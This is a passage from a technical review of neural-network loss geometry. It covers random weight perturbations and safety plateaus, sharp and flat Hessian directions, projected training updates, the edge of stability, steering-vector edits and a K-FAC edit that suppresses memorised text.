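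The distances explain how this can happen. Each trial shift moves the model by 84, but only about 0.001 of that is along the gradient, either uphill or downhill. In the simplest version of the analysis, with a linear score and a learning rate η, the combined step moves η up the gradient and η√((d−1)/30) in other directions. For η = 0.0005, these distances are 0.0005 and about 7.6. The combined step is still almost entirely noise, but it is 11 times shorter than a trial shift, so curvature lowers the score about 120 times less. Its component along the gradient is half the typical size of a trial shift's, but it points uphill on average.

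### Fine-tuning directions

Chen and colleagues took the difference in weights between Qwen2.5-7B and fine-tuned versions of it, and rescaled each difference to the length of the random shifts. Safety held up about as well in the direction of Qwen2.5-7B-1M, an official later version, as in a random direction. It held up over a narrower range in the direction of a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers.

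They also computed gradients from two sets of programming examples, one of secure code and one of code with hidden security flaws. The knowledge score had similarly wide plateaus along both gradients, but the safety score's plateau was much narrower along the gradient from the flawed code. Moving a given distance along a direction can therefore harm one ability without harming another.

Rescaling can take a model far beyond the point where training stopped, as the distances for Qwen2.5-7B show.

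| Move | Distance |
|---|---|
| Limit of Chen and colleagues' worst-case guarantee | about 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 |
| To the base model, before instruction training | 26 |
| To Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152 |
| Random shift with σ = 0.003 | 251 |

Even the longer of the two Alpaca runs would have to move the model 80 times farther to match the random shift. The narrower plateau therefore comes from extrapolating the Alpaca update, and a model actually fine-tuned on Alpaca is well inside the plateau.

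The guarantee in the first row holds for every direction, but it applies to an average over many randomly shifted copies of the model. Moving the centre of these copies by much less than σ leaves their distribution nearly unchanged, so their average score can't change much. The simplest bound on this change is the distance moved divided by √(2π)σ. With σ = 0.003 and scores between 0 and 1, this bound is useless beyond a distance of 0.0075. Even the shorter Alpaca run moved the model more than 30 times that distance.

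Chen and colleagues also propose that random noise sets an upper limit on the harm from benign fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is meant to improve a model. Their own measurements contradict this when both move the weights equally far. They pretrained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights on one collection of web text and fine-tuned it on another, C4. Fine-tuning that moved the weights by 0.00005√d raised the loss on the original text from 3.05 to 3.51, while a random shift a hundred times longer raised it only to 3.07. If both rises were purely quadratic, the curvature along the fine-tuning direction would be more than 100,000 times the average.

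Robustness to noise may help to rank models by how much they will forget, even if it doesn't predict how much damage a given distance will do. This weaker version of the proposal has better support. Adding random noise to the weights during pretraining made the model more robust to random shifts. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned that model, it also forgot the least at the longest distances.

The training method affects how closely a fine-tuning direction resembles a random one. Hoy, Wang and Pan (*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown with evolution strategies and with GRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement-learning method. Both methods raised accuracy from 20.5% to about 75%, but evolution strategies moved the weights by 87 and GRPO by only 1.

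Nearly all of the longer move was a random walk. Hoy and colleagues derive that T steps with N trial shifts each should produce a random displacement of η√(dT/N), where d is the number of weights. With their settings (η = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30) and 4 billion weights, the formula gives 87, which matches the distance they measured. After training on three more tasks, the predicted and measured distances were both 173.

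They then moved the base model along each update direction. Along the GRPO direction, accuracy on the trained task reached its final level within a very short distance and soon fell. Along the evolution-strategies direction, it rose much more gradually. Moving along the evolution-strategies direction hurt performance on two general benchmarks about as much as moving along a random one, and moving along the GRPO direction hurt it more per unit of distance.

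But the models that training produced show the opposite ranking. After all four tasks, the GRPO model had moved by only 1.84, and its MMLU score rose from 77.5% to 78.3%. The evolution-strategies model had moved by 173, far enough to lower its score to 73.8%.

### Plateaus and the choice of score

Chen and colleagues see plateaus when they count right answers but not when they measure likelihood. They use this difference to explain why Peng and colleagues, who measured likelihood in 2024, found a gradual decline.

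A right-or-wrong score can stay flat and then drop sharply even when the underlying change is smooth. Suppose a model writes 100-token answers, the top token leads the runner-up by 5 logits at every position, and changing any one token makes the answer wrong. Suppose also that a random shift changes each lead independently by a normally distributed amount, with a standard deviation proportional to the size of the shift.

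| Standard deviation of the change in lead | Positions that flip | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003% | 0.003% |
| 1.67 | 0.13% | 13% |
| 2.5 | 2.3% | 90% |

The score stays level at first, then collapses before the distance has tripled. In this simple model, larger leads would widen the plateau. That could explain why Chen and colleagues found wider plateaus on easier tasks and in larger models, if the language model is more confident in those cases.

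Chen and colleagues reply that thresholding alone would not explain why the wording changes on the plateau. In their example, they asked Qwen2.5-7B for help with a crime and applied nine random shifts with σ = 0.01. The model always chose its most likely token, so only the shifts could change its output. It refused every time, but its wording varied.

This rules out the simplest explanation, that the shifts are too small to change any top token, but there could still be a threshold at the level of whole answers. Many different sentences count as a refusal, so the wording can change a lot before the score does. A single request that the model refuses firmly is also a weak test. A stronger test would track the total probability of a correct answer over many sampled responses to each question. If that probability also stayed constant, scoring alone would not explain the plateau.

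### Useful variants near the pretrained weights

An unchanged average can also hide gains and losses on particular tasks. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) applied random shifts with σ = 0.005 to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, none of 500 shifted copies of the smallest model matched the original's accuracy, but 64% of the largest model's copies did at least as well as their original. On Countdown, the share that did at least as well rose from 8% for the smallest model to 60% for the largest.

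The comparison clearly shows that the larger model tolerates a shift that damages the smaller one, but these shares alone don't show that many copies are better than the original. If a shift changed which borderline problems a model solved but not its ability, about half of the copies would beat the original on any given test, and a few more would tie. A share of 60 to 64% is not far above that.

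A selection test gives better evidence of real improvement. Gan and Isola chose the best copies using 200 training problems and evaluated them on separate test problems. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the single best copy clearly outperformed the original. They got larger gains by letting the 50 best copies vote on each answer.

Some of the gain comes from correcting the format of answers. With Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points came from problems that the original model had solved but presented in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. These figures are for the vote of 50 copies, so voting probably accounts for part of the gain too.

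Across seven tasks in math, coding, story writing and chemistry, the copies that did well on one task often did badly on another, especially in larger models.

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. When the network had been trained on several kinds of curve, random shifts produced varied continuations, some of which fitted a straight test line better than the original did. When it had been trained only on straight lines, it already fitted the test line almost perfectly, so the shifts did not improve the fit. In an untrained network, the shifts barely changed the predictions. Variety in the training data seems to matter, though Gan and Isola leave open whether it also explains the result in language models.

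### Sharp components of steering vectors

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the output of a layer to push the model towards some behaviour. This is equivalent to changing the layer's bias, a vector of weights that the layer adds to its output for every input, so steering also perturbs the model's weights. It involves only a few thousand weights, which makes sharp directions easier to find.

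In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for three models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. For each behaviour, they averaged the difference in activations within 20 pairs of contrasting examples. To find the sharp directions, they chose a token that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and used its negative log-probability as the loss. They then ran 40 Lanczos steps on the Hessian of this loss with respect to the steering vector, and removed the vector's components along the 15 eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues.

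These components made up 1 to 5% of the steering vectors' squared length. The models' layers output vectors of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers, so by the k/d rule a random vector would have about 0.4% of its squared length in 15 given directions. The steering vectors therefore overlapped with the sharp directions roughly 2 to 14 times as much as a random vector would. Removing the components shortened the steering vectors by less than 3%.

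This small edit had a large effect on the text the models wrote. In all nine sentiment settings, the edited vector made the text more positive than the original vector did. In one layer of the Mistral model, the edit raised the sentiment score from 0.67 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1.

In the sycophancy tests, the vectors were meant to make the models correct a user's misconceptions, but the original vectors tended to make them less honest. The edited vectors did better in all ten settings, and the result held when Azizi and colleagues increased the number of test prompts from 50 to 200. The gains were modest, from 0.011 to 0.089 on an honesty score that runs from 0 to 1. They also varied the number of directions removed in a Llama model. Removing five worked best, but only restored the honesty of the unsteered model. Removing 25 was worse than leaving the vector alone, presumably because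 it also removed useful parts.

Azizi and colleagues also argue that the sharp component accounts for essentially all of the change in a Llama model's output distribution. They steered with that component alone and got nearly the same KL divergence as with the whole vector, about 19 nats. However, the component held 2.6% of the vector's squared length, and they had first stretched it to the length of the whole vector, making it about six times longer. The removal test is better evidence because it leaves the rest of the vector at its original size. Removing the sharp component cut the divergence to between a quarter and a third of its original value.

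In a sentiment test on Qwen, removing the 15 directions in which activations vary most made the behaviour worse, while removing the sharp directions preserved it. A closer control would remove a part of the steering vector that lies outside the sharp subspace and is as long as the sharp part.

Each Hessian was computed from only 12 prompts, so the sharp directions may be partly specific to those prompts. The cutoff at 15 doesn't fall at a clear spectral gap. The largest eigenvalue was typically only about four times the sixteenth, and in one sentiment setting only 1.7 times. When Azizi and colleagues replaced the single target token with several positive and negative ones, the new sharp subspace had an average cosine of 0.61 with the old one, though the edited vector worked about as well. Computing a Hessian takes about 40 seconds per layer, so it would be quick to repeat the calculation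 on another 12 prompts and compare the two subspaces.

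## Removing directions from training updates

Sharp directions made up only a few percent of a steering vector, but they often make up most of an ordinary training step. Update projections keep or discard part of each step, and using them to remove the sharp directions can still leave training almost unaffected.

### A gradient concentrated in a few directions

In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018), Guy Gur-Ari, Daniel Roberts and Ethan Dyer measured how much of the gradient lies in the dominant subspace, the span of the top k Hessian eigenvectors for a problem with k classes. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST and two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using SGD, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. But they measured the gradient over the whole training set. The share of the gradient's squared length in the top ten directions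 started small and soon rose close to 1.

For a wider range of networks, they used a test that needs less computation, the cosine between g and Hg. Hg lies mostly along sharp directions, so the cosine is usually high only if g also lies mostly along them. They expected a cosine of about 0.87 for a random vector in the dominant subspace. The measured averages ranged from 0.86, for networks trained on random labels, to 0.99. This is weaker evidence than the direct measurement, because a gradient along a single flat eigenvector would also give a cosine of 1.

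They then argued that learning might happen mostly in a tiny subspace. To first order, a small step −ηg against the gradient g changes the loss by −η‖g‖². If almost all of g lies in the dominant subspace, following only that part should lower the loss almost as fast, provided the linear approximation holds.

### Keeping one part of each step

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this inference on three small networks, using squared-error loss and batches of 50 examples.

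| Network | Training data | Dominant directions (k) | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 5,000 MNIST digits | 10 | 0.01 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 0.001 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 1,000 film-review sentences (SST2) | 2 | 0.001 |

At each step they computed the alignment χ = ‖Pg‖/‖g‖, where P projects onto the dominant subspace and g is the gradient over all the training data. When a running average of χ passed 0.95, they switched from SGD to either Dom-SGD, which keeps only the dominant part of each step, or Bulk-SGD, which keeps only the rest. At χ = 0.95, the dominant part of the gradient accounts for about 90% of its squared length. By the first-order argument, Dom-SGD should make about 90% of the normal progress and Bulk-SGD about 10%.

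Dom-SGD instead stopped lowering the loss in all three networks and slowly raised it over a long run. Bulk-SGD lowered the loss about as well as SGD. The networks still had plenty to learn, since the convolutional network classified only 53% of its training examples correctly at the switch, and the transformer 69%. Dom-SGD also failed with cross-entropy loss and in two standard image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet8.

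After the switch, Dom-SGD stayed close to the weights it started from, while SGD and Bulk-SGD moved much farther, at similar rates. The dominant parts of the steps were large but mostly cancelled out, which may help explain the result.

Song and colleagues then removed the sampling noise by switching the fully connected network, after 20,000 steps of SGD, to full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from all 5,000 images. The alignment fell from near 1 to near 0 almost at once, although the loss and the top eigenvalues changed smoothly. Switching from full-batch descent to SGD brought the alignment back just as quickly. Using smaller batches or adding random noise to full-batch steps also raised the alignment.

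SGD and full-batch runs that started from the same weights stayed much closer to each other than to those weights. Two training runs can therefore follow almost the same path even when their gradients are almost perpendicular.

### A noisy valley

Song and colleagues reproduced this with two weights and the loss

L = ½(1000x² + y²)

This is a valley with steep walls along x and a floor that slopes gently along y. The gradient is (1000x, y). At x = 0.01, y = 0.5, it is (10, 0.5), and its x component is 99.9% as long as the whole gradient. But of the loss of 0.175 at that point, only 0.05 comes from x and 0.125 comes from y, so training along x alone can remove at most 29% of it.

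Full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0001 multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.9999 at each step. If x and y both start at 1, the gradient points almost entirely along y after about 130 steps, because x is by then nearly zero.

To add noise, Song and colleagues treated L as the average of two losses, L + 100xy and L − 100xy, which play the role of two training examples. SGD picks one at random for each step, so x changes to

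0.9x − 0.01y or 0.9x + 0.01y

For a given y, one example has its minimum at x = −0.1y and the other at x = 0.1y. Each step moves x a tenth of the way towards one of these points, so x never settles at zero. If v is the average of x² once the fluctuations are steady, then v = 0.81v + 0.0001y². This gives v = 0.0001y²/0.19, so x is typically about 0.023y from the valley floor.

At y = 0.5 the typical distance is about 0.011, so the point (0.01, 0.5) is typical of SGD's path. The typical gradient along x is 1000 × 0.023y, or 23 times the gradient along y. This ratio stays the same all the way down the valley.

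With ordinary SGD, y halves about every 7,000 steps. If training switches to dominant-only steps at (0.01, 0.5), y stays at 0.5 while x keeps fluctuating, and the loss hovers around 0.19. With bulk-only steps, x stays at 0.01 while y keeps shrinking, and the loss is about 0.08 after 7,000 steps.

In the model, bulk-only training can never remove the 0.05 of loss from the frozen x, whereas ordinary SGD removes it gradually because the fluctuations in x shrink along with y. In the real networks, however, Bulk-SGD kept up with SGD for thousands of steps. Either the dominant directions held very little of the remaining loss, or they rotated during training, so that later bulk steps could remove some of it.

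### When a dominant step lowers the loss

The first-order argument fails because it leaves out the quadratic term, to which the noise also contributes. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, worked out when each kind of projected step helps on a quadratic loss. Let hᵢ be the curvature along eigenvector i, cᵢ the distance from the minimum along it, and κᵢ² the variance of the gradient noise along it. The expected change in loss after one step is

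−η Σhᵢ²cᵢ² + ½η² Σhᵢ(hᵢ²cᵢ² + κᵢ²)

where both sums run over only the directions that the step keeps. The loss is therefore expected to fall when

η < 2Σhᵢ²cᵢ² / Σhᵢ(hᵢ²cᵢ² + κᵢ²)

At (0.01, 0.5) in the valley, the noise has a variance of 2,500 along x and 1 along y. The learning rate limit is 200/2,600,000, or about 0.000077, for a dominant step and 0.5/1.25, or 0.4, for a bulk step. The learning rate of 0.0001 is above the first limit and below the second, so on average a dominant step raises the loss by 0.003 and a bulk step lowers it by 0.000025.

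At the typical distance from the valley floor, the learning-rate limit for a dominant step is exactly 0.0001, the rate in use. At that rate, the slope along x lowers the loss by as much as the noise raises it, so the fluctuations stay the same size. With a lower learning rate, dominant steps would make some progress, but only until x settled into smaller fluctuations.

Deng and colleagues prove that the limit is lower for dominant steps than for bulk steps unless the gradient's alignment, the dominant share of its squared length, exceeds a critical value. This value approaches 1 as the ratio between dominant and bulk eigenvalues grows. In the valley, the alignment at (0.01, 0.5) is 0.9975, below the critical value of about 0.9999996. The critical value falls as the loss approaches its minimum, so bulk steps may have the lower limit very late in training. The theory also assumes a fixed Hessian,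 whereas a real network's Hessian changes during training.

They also calculate the alignment that SGD eventually reaches with a constant learning rate. If the noise is equally strong in every direction and the learning rate is small, the average squared distance from the minimum along direction i settles at about ηκ²/2hᵢ. Multiplying by hᵢ² gives a squared gradient of ηκ²hᵢ/2, which is proportional to the curvature. The fraction of the squared gradient in the dominant directions therefore equals the dominant eigenvalues' share of the sum of all eigenvalues. In simulations with 500 weights and 50 dominant directions, the alignment first fell and then rose to a steady level, which was closer to 1 when the gap between the dominant eigenvalues and the rest was wider. Gradient noise in real networks is stronger along sharp directions, which should raise the alignment further.

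### The edge of stability

Full-batch descent has no sampling noise, but its gradient can also align with the dominant subspace if the learning rate η is large. On a quadratic loss with curvature h, each step multiplies the distance x from the valley floor by 1 − ηh. When h is above 1/η, x changes sign at every step, shrinking if h is below 2/η and growing if h is above 2/η. In the valley, where h = 1000, x grows at learning rates above 0.002. With η = 0.0021, x goes from 0.01 to −0.011 and then to 0.0121.

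In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that the top Hessian eigenvalue usually rises during full-batch training until it is about 2/η, this limit, and then hovers at or just above it. This regime is called the edge of stability. In one network trained with η = 0.01, the top eigenvalue reached 200 and the weights began to oscillate along its eigenvector. The loss spiked about 215 steps later, but then continued to fall unevenly.

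Cohen and colleagues also cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run. The top eigenvalue immediately started to rise again and stopped only at the new limit, so the larger learning rate had been holding the curvature down.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why the oscillation doesn't grow forever. Near the valley floor, the loss contains the term ½Sx², where S is the top eigenvalue and depends on the other weights. The gradient of this term includes ½x²∇S, so each step also pushes the weights towards lower curvature. The push grows with the square of the oscillation. If s = S − 2/η is the amount by which the curvature exceeds the limit, each step changes x and s approximately to

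x → −(1 + ηs)x

s → s + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the curvature, and β = ‖∇S‖². While |x| is small, s rises. Once s is positive, the oscillation grows, and when |x| exceeds √(2α/β), s begins to fall. When s drops below zero, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle starts again. Meanwhile the weights keep moving downhill in other directions, so the loss falls over longer periods. The derivation assumes that only one eigenvalue has reached the limit.

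The gradient along the top eigenvector is Sx, or about 2x/η, and it reverses at every step. It can make up most of the gradient and still cancel almost completely over two steps. Song and colleagues saw this in the fully connected network, which they trained by full-batch gradient descent with η = 0.1. The gradient's alignment with the dominant subspace rose sharply to nearly 1 as the top eigenvalue reached 2/η = 20. When they switched optimisers at step 2,500, dominant-only training stopped making progress, while bulk-only training lowered the loss as well as the original optimiser did. They got the same result with SAM, which has its own limit on the curvature.

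Both causes of alignment may be present when language models train. Meterez and colleagues found that their language model trained close to one of two stability limits, depending on the batch size. With small batches, gradient noise set the limit, so halving the batch made training unstable. With a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate that decayed over the run, the curvature and the learning rate set the limit, as in full-batch gradient descent.

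### Momentum and Adam

Most practical optimisers don't step straight along the gradient. Those with momentum add a fraction of the previous update to each new one. With a fraction of 0.9, a gradient component that stays constant eventually produces steps 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times as large as it would without momentum, while one that reverses every time produces steps only 1/(1 + 0.9) = 0.53 times as large. Momentum should therefore amplify steady progress along the valley and damp the oscillation across it.

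To measure this, Song and colleagues defined an effective learning rate for each part of the gradient. For the dominant part it is

(θₜ − θₜ₊₁)ᵀPg / ‖Pg‖²

This is the learning rate at which plain gradient descent would have moved the same distance along Pg. Replacing P with I − P gives the rate for the bulk. They averaged both rates over the first 1,000 steps of full-batch training.

| Optimiser | Transformer, dominant | Transformer, bulk | Fully connected, dominant | Fully connected, bulk |
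|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| With momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 | 0.0012 | 0.1005 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 | 0.3317 | 0.4021 |
| Adam | 0.0004 | 2.6639 | 0.0356 | 0.7301 |

In the fully connected network, momentum raised the bulk rate almost exactly tenfold. Optimisers with higher bulk rates also tended to train faster, but the comparison covers only four optimisers, which differ in other ways too. The low dominant rates are averages over steps in both directions. For Adam on the transformer, the standard deviation of the dominant rate was 0.0101, about 25 times the mean.

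Updates made with momentum or Adam are less aligned with the dominant subspace than those of SGD. In the fully connected network, the alignment was between 0.5 and 0.8 with momentum and between 0.05 and 0.5 with Adam. Keeping only the dominant part of each update still stopped the loss from falling in both cases, so this failure doesn't depend on near-complete alignment.

### What the dominant part does for training

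Bulk-only training changes the curvature of the loss, even when it lowers the loss at a normal rate. Song and colleagues found that the top eigenvalues fell under Dom-SGD but rose faster under Bulk-SGD than under SGD. At the edge of stability, bulk-only steps pushed the top eigenvalue past 2/η. Damian and colleagues' equations suggest that this happens because, without steps along the top eigenvector, the displacement in that direction no longer grows when the curvature exceeds 2/η, and that growth is what normally brings the curvature back down.

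High curvature does no harm along directions in which the weights no longer move, but it can spread to other directions. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, trained small image classifiers with Bulk-SGD from the first step and recomputed the eigenvectors every ten steps. When training remained stable, test accuracy was often close to that of SGD. At larger learning rates, training frequently diverged. Eigenvalues rose across the whole spectrum, so curvature also became high outside the removed subspace.

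Zakarin and Singh also found that dominant steps do lower the loss early in training. When they switched to Dom-SGD after only 30 steps on MNIST, the loss continued to fall until about step 50, and Bulk-SGD reduced the loss more slowly over this period. This fits the valley model, in which a network that starts high on a steep wall first has to come down it.

The dominant part may also affect how well a network handles new data. Zakarin and Singh gave the two parts of the gradient different learning rates on CIFAR-10. A larger bulk rate gave lower training loss, but the best test accuracy came when the dominant rate was relatively high. But in a preliminary test by Song and colleagues on the full MNIST dataset, Bulk-SGD matched SGD on test accuracy. MNIST is an easy task, so a small difference may not show up.

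Rescaling the two parts can therefore be safer than removing one. In *BSFA*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 2 million weights on SST2 and rescaled each part after 4,000 steps. Scaling the dominant part by factors from 0.1 to 3 barely changed the training speed, but larger factors caused more spikes in the loss. Tripling only the bulk part made training substantially faster, while tripling both parts made it diverge.

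They used this to build a training method that shrinks the dominant part and enlarges the bulk part. When the dominant part was multiplied by 0.5 and the bulk part by 4, an image classifier took 50 epochs (passes through the training data) to reach the accuracy that normally took 200. On language models with 72 and 134 million weights, a version of the method trained about twice as fast as AdamW.

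For large models, Zhou and colleagues estimate the dominant subspace from recent updates instead of the Hessian. At a low learning rate, movement along the sharp directions dies out first, so the main update direction can be flat. At a high learning rate, movement along the sharp directions can last longer. They prove that recent gradients recover the sharp directions if η(h₁ + h₂) > 2, where η is the learning rate, h₁ is the smallest dominant curvature, and h₂ is the curvature shared by all the other directions.

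In the valley, this requires a learning rate above 2/1001, just below the stability limit of 2/1000. Between these two values, the oscillation across the valley decays more slowly than the movement along it. The proof doesn't include sampling noise, which can also keep the sharp components from decaying away at lower learning rates. On SST2, the subspace estimated from updates was nearly the same as the one computed from the Hessian.

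### Filtering out the dominant directions as noise

*DOME* (Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues, 2026) removes the directions in which gradients vary most between examples. It estimates these directions from the covariance of the per-example gradients and updates the estimate with each new batch. In image classifiers, the top eigenvectors of this covariance resemble those of the Hessian. The method then projects the estimated directions out of the batch gradient before the optimiser uses it.

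In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, 100 directions were removed from the training updates. In a network with 11 million weights trained on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, 200 were removed. After the same number of steps, the runs with directions removed had slightly lower training loss and slightly higher accuracy than ordinary training.

The benefit was larger when they compressed the gradient, as distributed systems do to reduce communication. Their compression projects a gradient with d entries onto m random directions and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction error is typically about √(d/m) times as long as the gradient, so a large component that contributes nothing to learning still adds error in every other direction. In the valley at (0.01, 0.5), removing the component of 10 along x would make the gradient, and therefore the error, about 20 times shorter without affecting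 the useful component along y.

On MNIST, filtering before compression preserved much more accuracy at high compression rates. At thousandfold compression, removing even ten or fewer directions helped. Accuracy improved as the filter removed up to about 100 directions and declined when it removed many more, presumably because it was then discarding useful parts of the gradient.

A filter also tolerates errors in the estimated subspace better than dominant-only training does. If the estimate is slightly out of date, some noise gets through, but learning continues. A method that keeps only an estimated subspace can stop learning if it misses the useful directions.

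### The bulk of the training Jacobian

In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) restricted training to a subspace they call the bulk of the training Jacobian, and the network failed to learn. This seems to contradict the results above, but those concern the bulk of a different matrix.

Training turns a vector of initial weights θ₀ into a vector of final weights f(θ₀). The training Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial ones:

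J = ∂f(θ₀)/∂θ₀

A small change δ to the initial weights changes the final weights by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of the final weights with respect to the initial weights. The singular values of J measure how much training stretches or shrinks changes along different directions. Directions with singular values very close to 1 form the Jacobian's bulk, and training leaves changes along them almost unaltered.

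For the loss ½θᵀHθ and very small steps, the weights after training time t (the learning rate times the number of steps) are exp(−Ht)θ₀. A direction with curvature h then has a singular value of e^(−ht). Suppose we add to the valley a third weight z that doesn't affect the loss, and train for 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, so that t = 2.

| Weight | Curvature | Group by Hessian, k = 1 | Singular value of J | Group by Jacobian |
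|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1000 | dominant | about 0 | below 1 |
| y | 1 | bulk | 0.14 | below 1 |
| z | 0 | bulk | 1 | bulk |

The Hessian's bulk contains y as well as z, so training inside it can make progress by lowering y. Training inside the Jacobian's bulk accomplishes nothing, because that bulk contains only z and the loss has no slope along z.

Belrose and Scherlis computed the Jacobian for a network with 4,810 weights that classifies small images of digits. About 3,000 singular values were extremely close to 1. Roughly 500 were larger than 1, which can happen where the loss curves downwards, and about 750 were clearly smaller than 1. Changing the trained weights along the bulk, the directions with singular values near 1, hardly affected the network's predictions on test images, just as changing z would have no effect on the loss.

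Training worked about as well as usual when it excluded the Jacobian's bulk. It also worked when restricted to between a few hundred and about a thousand directions with singular values above 1, or to a similar number with singular values below 1. When restricted to the directions with singular values closest to 1, training worked only if it included about 4,000 of them, which extended well beyond the bulk.

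The two experiments also differ in timing. Belrose and Scherlis fixed their subspace at the start, while Song and colleagues switched partway through training and used eigenvectors of the current Hessian. The later start alone can't explain the different results, because Zakarin and Singh trained networks with Bulk-SGD from the first step.

With ten classes, the Hessian's bulk in the digit network has 4,800 dimensions, about 1,800 more than the Jacobian's. If the valley model is right, many of these extra directions should be like y, with curvature low enough to count as flat but enough slope for the network to learn along them. The network is small enough to compute both matrices in full, so one could test this by restricting training to directions in the Hessian's bulk but outside the Jacobian's.

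## Removing flat directions from trained weights

Merullo and colleagues edited a trained language model by deleting the flat components of a few weight matrices and keeping the sharp ones. The edited model could no longer reproduce most of the text it had memorised. It also became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but its reasoning was about as good as before.

### The edit, step by step

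The main experiment used OLMo-2 7B, a 32-layer model whose training text is public. In layers 23, 24 and 25, Merullo and colleagues edited the gate and up projections, the two matrices that read the input of a layer's feed-forward block. For each matrix W they followed these steps:

1. Take the eigenvectors of the two K-FAC matrices, computed from about 20 million tokens: vⱼ with eigenvalues μⱼ from A (inputs), and uᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ from G (output gradients).
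2. Rotate W into this basis by computing the coefficients Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ, so that W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ.
3. Rank the components by their estimated curvature λᵢμⱼ, and keep them from the top down until their curvatures add up to 60% of the total.
4. Set all other coefficients to zero and rotate back.

For example, if G has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and A has eigenvalues 4 and 1, the four components have curvatures 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The sharpest component already accounts for 60% of the total, so the edit keeps it and deletes the other three.

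The ranking ignores the size of the coefficients, although the estimated increase in loss from removing a component is half the curvature times the coefficient squared. Suppose the coefficients in the example are 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, in the same order. Removing each component alone would raise the loss by an estimated 1.5, 2, 6 and 4.5, so the edit keeps the component whose removal would raise the loss least. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a project to reproduce the edit on the 1-billion-weight OLMo-2, includes a planned comparison of the original ranking with one by λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ², but it lists no results of its own yet.

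### Recitation and ordinary text

To find memorised passages, Merullo and colleagues gave the model 64 tokens of its training text and checked whether it predicted the next 48 exactly. They also collected 512 historical quotations whose last 8 tokens the model could complete.

They compared their edit with two alternatives. Singular-value truncation deletes the components of W with the smallest singular values and requires no data. BalancedSubnet, which Sakarvadia and colleagues published in 2025, trains a mask that switches off individual weights. It needs a list of memorised passages to forget and a sample of ordinary text to preserve.

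| OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations completed exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular-value truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet worked well on text similar to its list but left most of the quotations intact. Singular-value truncation did about as well as the K-FAC edit on this model. The K-FAC edit had a clearer lead on the 1-billion-weight OLMo-2, where it left 28% of quotations intact, compared with 40% for truncation and 57% for BalancedSubnet.

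Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the average loss on ordinary text went up noticeably, by ln(22.8/19.0), or 0.18 nats per token.

The edit usually changed much more than one token in a passage. A single wrong token is enough to fail the exact recitation test, but a looser score, which accepts a passage if at least three quarters of it matches, also fell, to 8.8%.

Some of the memorised text could still be recovered. When Merullo and colleagues perturbed the positions of the prompts, the average length of exactly matching text rose from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. They do not claim to have deleted the memories, and they expect further training could bring some of them back.

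Computing the directions requires no examples of memorised text, but Merullo and colleagues used half of their memorised training passages to find which layers and cutoffs worked for the edit. They did not use the quotations in this search, so the 16.1% is the better guide to how the edit affects memorised text in general.

### Facts, arithmetic and logic

The edit affected other abilities very unevenly.

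| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and math problems | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. On a problem asking for the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original model, including the correct final sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. On exam questions from MMLU-Pro, the math score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score stayed at about 26%.

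Results on individual tasks suggest that the edit mainly hurts exact work with quantities. In BigBench-Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, the score for evaluating true-or-false expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. But the score for counting objects in a list fell from 62.4% to 39.6%, and the score for multistep arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%. The arithmetic score after the edit was only 40% of the original, well below the range in the table.

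Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. In a test of 26 kinds of fact, it barely changed for common ones, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% relative to the original for the chief executives of companies.

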